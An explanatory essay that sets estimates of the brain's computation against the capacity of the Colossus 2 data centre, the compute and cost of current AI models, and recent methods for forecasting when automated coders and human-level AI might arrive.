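In August 2026 Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200 chips and 330,000 GB300s. Epoch AI rates each at about 5 × 10^15 operations a second, using 8-bit numbers:

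440,000 × (5 × 10^15) = 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second.

By November the total had reached about 2.9 × 10^21 operations per second. In theory, one data centre can now perform almost three times as many operations per second as Dettmers attributed to the brain in 2015. He thought then that 2078 was the most realistic date for a single machine to reach the brain's rate.

The margin depends on the precision of the numbers used, because the same machine can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports that Huawei promised 5.24 × 10^20 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 10^21 with 4-bit ones. Dettmers didn't say what precision a brain model would need. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for a synapse, but many training runs use 16 bits for at least part of the work.

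| Colossus 2, November 2026 | Operations per second | Compared with 10^21 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, 8-bit | 2.9 × 10^21 | 2.9 times |
| Peak, 16-bit | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1.5 times |
| 16-bit at 20% utilisation | 2.9 × 10^20 | about a third |
| 1% of the 8-bit peak | 2.9 × 10^19 | about a thirtieth |

The last row is closest to the benchmark Dettmers used in 2015, on which the supercomputer Tianhe-2 reached about 1% of its theoretical peak. By that standard, Colossus 2 may still be five doublings short of his target.

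That standard may be too strict for his model of the brain, though. His formula uses each synapse in 6,250 operations at every time step, so a chip could do a lot of arithmetic for each number it read from memory. At one byte per synapse, reading all 8.6 × 10^14 synapses 200 times a second means moving 1.7 × 10^17 bytes a second. With 440,000 chips sharing the work, each would move 0.4 trillion bytes a second, a tenth of the speed assumed in the example of the chip that answers users. Memory traffic is a more serious obstacle for simple brain models, which need far fewer operations but use each stored number only once or twice.

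A data centre also may not work as one machine, since its buildings may not share a fast network. Three companies use Colossus 2 for different purposes. Even if one company had all of it, reaching 10^21 FLOP/s would only be enough to run a model that needs that much computing power, not to train one. Training on a billion seconds of experience at 10^21 FLOP/s would take 10^30 FLOP, or about 110 years on Colossus 2 with 16-bit numbers at 20% utilisation. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the same training would take about an hour.

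### Twenty watts against a gigawatt

Colossus 2 can draw as much power as 62 million brains. This gap mainly affects what a human-level system would cost to run, and is weaker evidence than it looks that computers have a long way to go. The brain's 20 watts is a limit set by what a body can feed and cool, whereas a data centre can use more power if somebody pays for it. Huawei's site at Horinger, for example, works despite using about two and a half times as much power per unit of computing as Colossus 2.

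The cost of this inefficiency depends on the estimate of the brain's computation. If a human-level system needs 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and runs at 20% utilisation, it requires about five H100-equivalents. Based on Colossus 2's figures, these draw 4.2 kilowatts, about 200 times as much as a brain. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 42 cents an hour. The hardware costs about $160,000, or $3.70 an hour if it runs continuously for five years. The total is around $4 an hour, less than a person's wage in most rich countries.

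The cost rises in proportion to the computation. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, the system would cost about $400 an hour, which might be worth paying for the work of an excellent lawyer or scientist. At 10^21 FLOP/s, it would use 4.2 gigawatts and cost about $4 million an hour. A large company or a government could afford to run it for a while, but almost nobody would use it to replace a worker until hardware or algorithms had become thousands of times more efficient.

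## What current AI systems achieve, set against brain estimates

Existing AI systems offer a direct test of the brain estimates. If a system does difficult mental work with far less than 10^21 FLOP/s, that work can't require 10^21 FLOP/s, however much computation the brain performs.

### What it takes to run a model

The largest version of Apertus needs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write ten tokens a second, which is about twice as fast as most people read. This is about one 700th of the brain's computation if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, and about one 700-millionth if it performs 10^21.

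Apertus is much weaker than the best models, though, and the companies that make those models keep the sizes secret. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* guesses from Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins that its Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. Ten tokens a second would then take 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly a hundredth of a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. The commenter's previous guess was 650 billion parameters, and newer models may be larger still.

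The price of a model's work is a check that doesn't depend on the model's size. GPT-5.6 Luna, Roodman and Bye's example of falling costs, answers 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly at 0.04 cents a question.

At the hardware costs of Colossus 2, about $4 pays for an hour of computing at 10^15 FLOP/s, so 0.04 cents buys at most roughly

0.0001 × 3,600 × 10^15 = 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP.

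If an expert needs ten minutes for one of these questions, a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s uses 6 × 10^17 FLOP in that time, about 1,700 times as much as the model. A brain that performs 10^21 FLOP/s uses 1.7 billion times as much as the model. If OpenAI sells its models at a loss, the model's true FLOP count is higher, but no plausible loss could account for a factor of a billion.

Solving harder problems can take many copies of a model working together for days. Even a thousand copies, each with 450 billion active parameters and writing 50 tokens a second, would use only 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That equals the computation of 45 brains at the lower estimate, or about 1/22,000 of one brain's at the higher estimate.

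### Training runs in human lifetimes

GPT-6 Astra's training run is the largest with a public estimate. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, puts it at nearly 10^27 calculations, more than 50 million times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-1 in 2018. Epoch AI instead lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

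Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new records. According to backslashN, that figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may have taken more, since the limit applies only to most of the models.

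The table uses the billion-second lifetime from Cotra's forecast, so the brain's computation over one lifetime is 10^24 FLOP at the lower brain estimate and 10^30 FLOP at the higher.

| Model | Training FLOP | Basis | At 10^15 FLOP/s | At 10^21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, largest version | 6.7 × 10^24 | Developers' count | 7 lifetimes | 2 hours |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | Developer's upper limit | under 100 lifetimes | under 28 hours |
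| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate | 500 lifetimes | 6 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | Outside estimate | nearly 1,000 lifetimes | under 12 days |

Ritchie (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that outside estimates like these can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30. Hardly any leading model of the past year has even a rough estimate. The estimates also leave out the experiments that come before a final training run. Epoch AI estimates that final runs accounted for only about 10% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. But even if GPT-6 Astra's final run used 30 times the estimated computation, and its whole development used ten times as much as that run, the total would still be less than a third of what a brain running at 10^21 FLOP/s would perform in one lifetime.

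If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the best models have needed far more computation than a person to learn what they know, which is consistent with their need for far more data. If it performs 10^21 FLOP/s, GPT-6 Astra would have learned to help with open problems in mathematics using less computation than a mathematician's brain performs in two weeks. Anyone who accepts the higher estimate has to explain why the brain achieves so little with its computation, or what else it uses that computation for.

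### What the best models can and can't do

AI has recently done work that very few people can do. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and scored 98% on the hardest level of the FrontierMath mathematics test. The best models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

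Outside mathematics and programming, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can use ordinary computer programs. The model took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI said the model probably marks the start of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

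OpenAI's own figures give some reason for doubt. The newer model fell short on more than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks, and an office worker with that record would need close supervision. Its score is still an improvement on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes a task.

None of these results involves moving a body through the physical world, where the standard for replacing a person is also high. A language model that could control a robot well enough to succeed at six physical tasks out of ten would be impressive, but a person with that success rate would struggle to keep a warehouse job.

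### Moravec's explanation

Hans Moravec argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that reasoning is easier to automate than seeing and moving. Computers could already match adults at draughts and on some intelligence tests, but they couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain are devoted to them. Abstract reasoning is recent, and the brain isn't especially good at it. It looks like a harder problem than seeing because people find it difficult and admire those who can do it.

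The same explanation weakens the test at the start of this section. Multiplying two three-digit numbers in your head takes perhaps 20 seconds. If your brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs 2 × 10^16 FLOP in that time, while a computer needs only one multiplication. Judging the brain by this task would put its computation at one FLOP every 20 seconds, which is clearly far too low. Brains do arithmetic very inefficiently, so we can learn almost nothing about how much computation it takes to cross a crowded kitchen from the fact that a machine beats people at arithmetic.

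AI's success at mathematics shows that 10^21 FLOP/s is far more than a lot of mathematics requires, and the same goes for answering advanced science questions and much programming. If research mathematics is more like arithmetic than like walking, this success doesn't show that the figure is too high for everything people do. A mathematician's brain may well perform 10^21 operations per second while working on a proof, but a machine can produce many proofs with far fewer.

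Moravec thought perception needed far less computation than that. He estimated 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain, based on what a robot needs to detect edges and motion. So his observation explains why machines learned to play draughts before they learned to see and move, but it doesn't support Dettmers's number in particular.

### Whether the tasks are too easy to check

Another reply is that AI does well mainly on tasks with checkable answers. A computer can verify a formal proof or compare the result of a physics calculation with the correct one. Developers can therefore let a model try such problems millions of times during training and reward it when it succeeds. A research report has no single correct answer to check it against. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does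 on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

This is a good objection to OpenAI's announcement, but it doesn't help the case for 10^21 FLOP/s. It would help only if the models did worse at open-ended work because they lacked computation. The objection suggests that they do worse because developers can't easily reward good work that nobody can check quickly. Faster hardware wouldn't show developers which of two research reports is better.

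It is also hard to call these systems narrow. In 2015 Dettmers expected AI to bring big changes as a set of powerful but narrow tools. A chess program is a fair example of such a tool. GPT-6 Astra solves mathematics problems, writes software and fills in tax forms with the same weights. Models do have strengths and weaknesses. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model a record score of 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. People's abilities usually vary between subjects by much more than that.

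Physical work is still an exception, and Dettmers's stricter definition includes it. But his reason for doubting that robots will learn such work was the cost of data, not the brain's FLOP/s.

### More computation or better methods?

The comparison gives more support to Carlsmith and Cotra. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Current models do expert work with less than that, so he was right about a large part of people's cognitive work, and perhaps too cautious.

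Cotra's forecast is harder to judge because she counted computation with 2020 algorithms. Before she adjusted it upwards, her lifetime anchor was the computation a brain does in a thousand lifetimes, or 10^27 FLOP, almost exactly the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, they are now about 730 times better, and GPT-6 Astra's training was equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The table compares that figure with three of her medians, assuming that effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year.

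| Anchor | Median FLOP | GPT-6 Astra's share | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | 10^28 | 70 times the median | before 2026 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | a fourteenth | late 2027 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | a 43,000th | early 2031 |

If GPT-6 Astra isn't transformative in Cotra's sense, the lifetime anchor was too low, as she suspected when she gave it a weight of 5%. The anchors she trusted more are still untested. The medium-horizon date is probably also too early, because spending can't keep growing at its recent rate until then.

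Training compute has also become a worse guide to what a model can do, as Yudkowsky would have expected. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4's developers used more data in its main stage of training than anyone had before, but testers didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

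Part of the reason is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that newly trained models are usually judged by how well they predict text, which doesn't measure the effect of this stage. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities, which Radar Digital quotes. Three versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

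Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, did the 2020 work showing that language models improve steadily with computation. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks better algorithms now matter so much that a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. That would be about a hundred human lifetimes of brain computation.

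This supports Yudkowsky's claim that knowledge, which nobody can plot on a graph, largely determines what a given amount of computation achieves. But according to the same article, Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because researchers use so much of it to run experiments and generate training data. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work of this kind. If companies can use computation to gain knowledge, forecasters may still learn something from how much computation a company has, though more from its total than from its largest training run.

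Ritchie points out that whether progress comes mainly from more computation or from better methods affects when human-level AI might arrive. Progress from more computation can't go faster than people can build chip factories, data centres and power lines. Better methods face fewer limits of this kind. Outsiders can't tell which contributes more, because the companies don't publish the training compute of their best models.

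### What forecasters measure now

Many forecasters now look at what AI systems can already do instead of estimating how much computation would match a brain. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The evaluation group METR publishes the best-known figures.

The AI Futures Model, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, originally used these time horizons to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. But nobody knows what time horizon such a system would have, or whether the trend will speed up as systems improve. The forecasters' 2026 update therefore added measures of how much AI speeds up programming at AI companies and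 how much money the leading company earns.

They give the most weight to the speed-up. In a simple version of their method, a speed-up of u means that programmers work u times as fast with AI as without it, and u − 1 grows exponentially. If an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, the time until it arrives is

months = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (u − 1)).

One of the forecasters estimates that the present speed-up is twofold and the doubling time is five months. These estimates give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table's other rows use higher and lower figures that the group discusses.

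| Speed-up now | Basis | Doubling time | Wait | From mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04-fold | Lowest figure from a METR study | 5 months | 44 months | early 2030 |
| 2-fold | One forecaster's best guess | 5 months | 21 months | spring 2028 |
| 4-fold | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 3.5 months | 9 months | spring 2027 |

The lowest figure is probably too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

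The revenue method uses the leading company's income, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The forecasters extend that trend to the income they think a company with an automated coder would have. They also compare events with the predictions in *AI 2027* and find that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. At 75% of the predicted pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

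These methods agree fairly well, but the same few people chose the inputs for all of them, and they admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. With one forecaster's settings, the full model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. That forecaster thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. All the dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible. AI that matches the best experts at nearly all cognitive work would come later than an automated coder.

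People can at least remeasure a speed-up every few months, which nobody can do with the number of FLOP in a synaptic event. But the best evidence is inside the companies. METR got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI does, which would help outside forecasters if other companies adopted the proposal.

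### A slower view

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect its effects to come more slowly, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they can use what AI can do. For example, a hospital that wants AI to diagnose patients has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes. On this view, we can't use estimates of the brain's computation or of how much AI speeds up programmers to predict when the changes most people care about will happen.

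In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also depends on employers adopting the machines, was 2116. The two questions were similar and appeared in the same survey, so part of the 69-year gap may reflect their wording. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can move such forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

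The faster and slower views make different predictions about the next few years. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI systems can complete several-week software projects without help or automate more than half of AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could accept that both had happened and still expect most workplaces to change gradually. They would find it harder to explain a year in which companies handed open-ended work to AI as readily as they have handed over programming.
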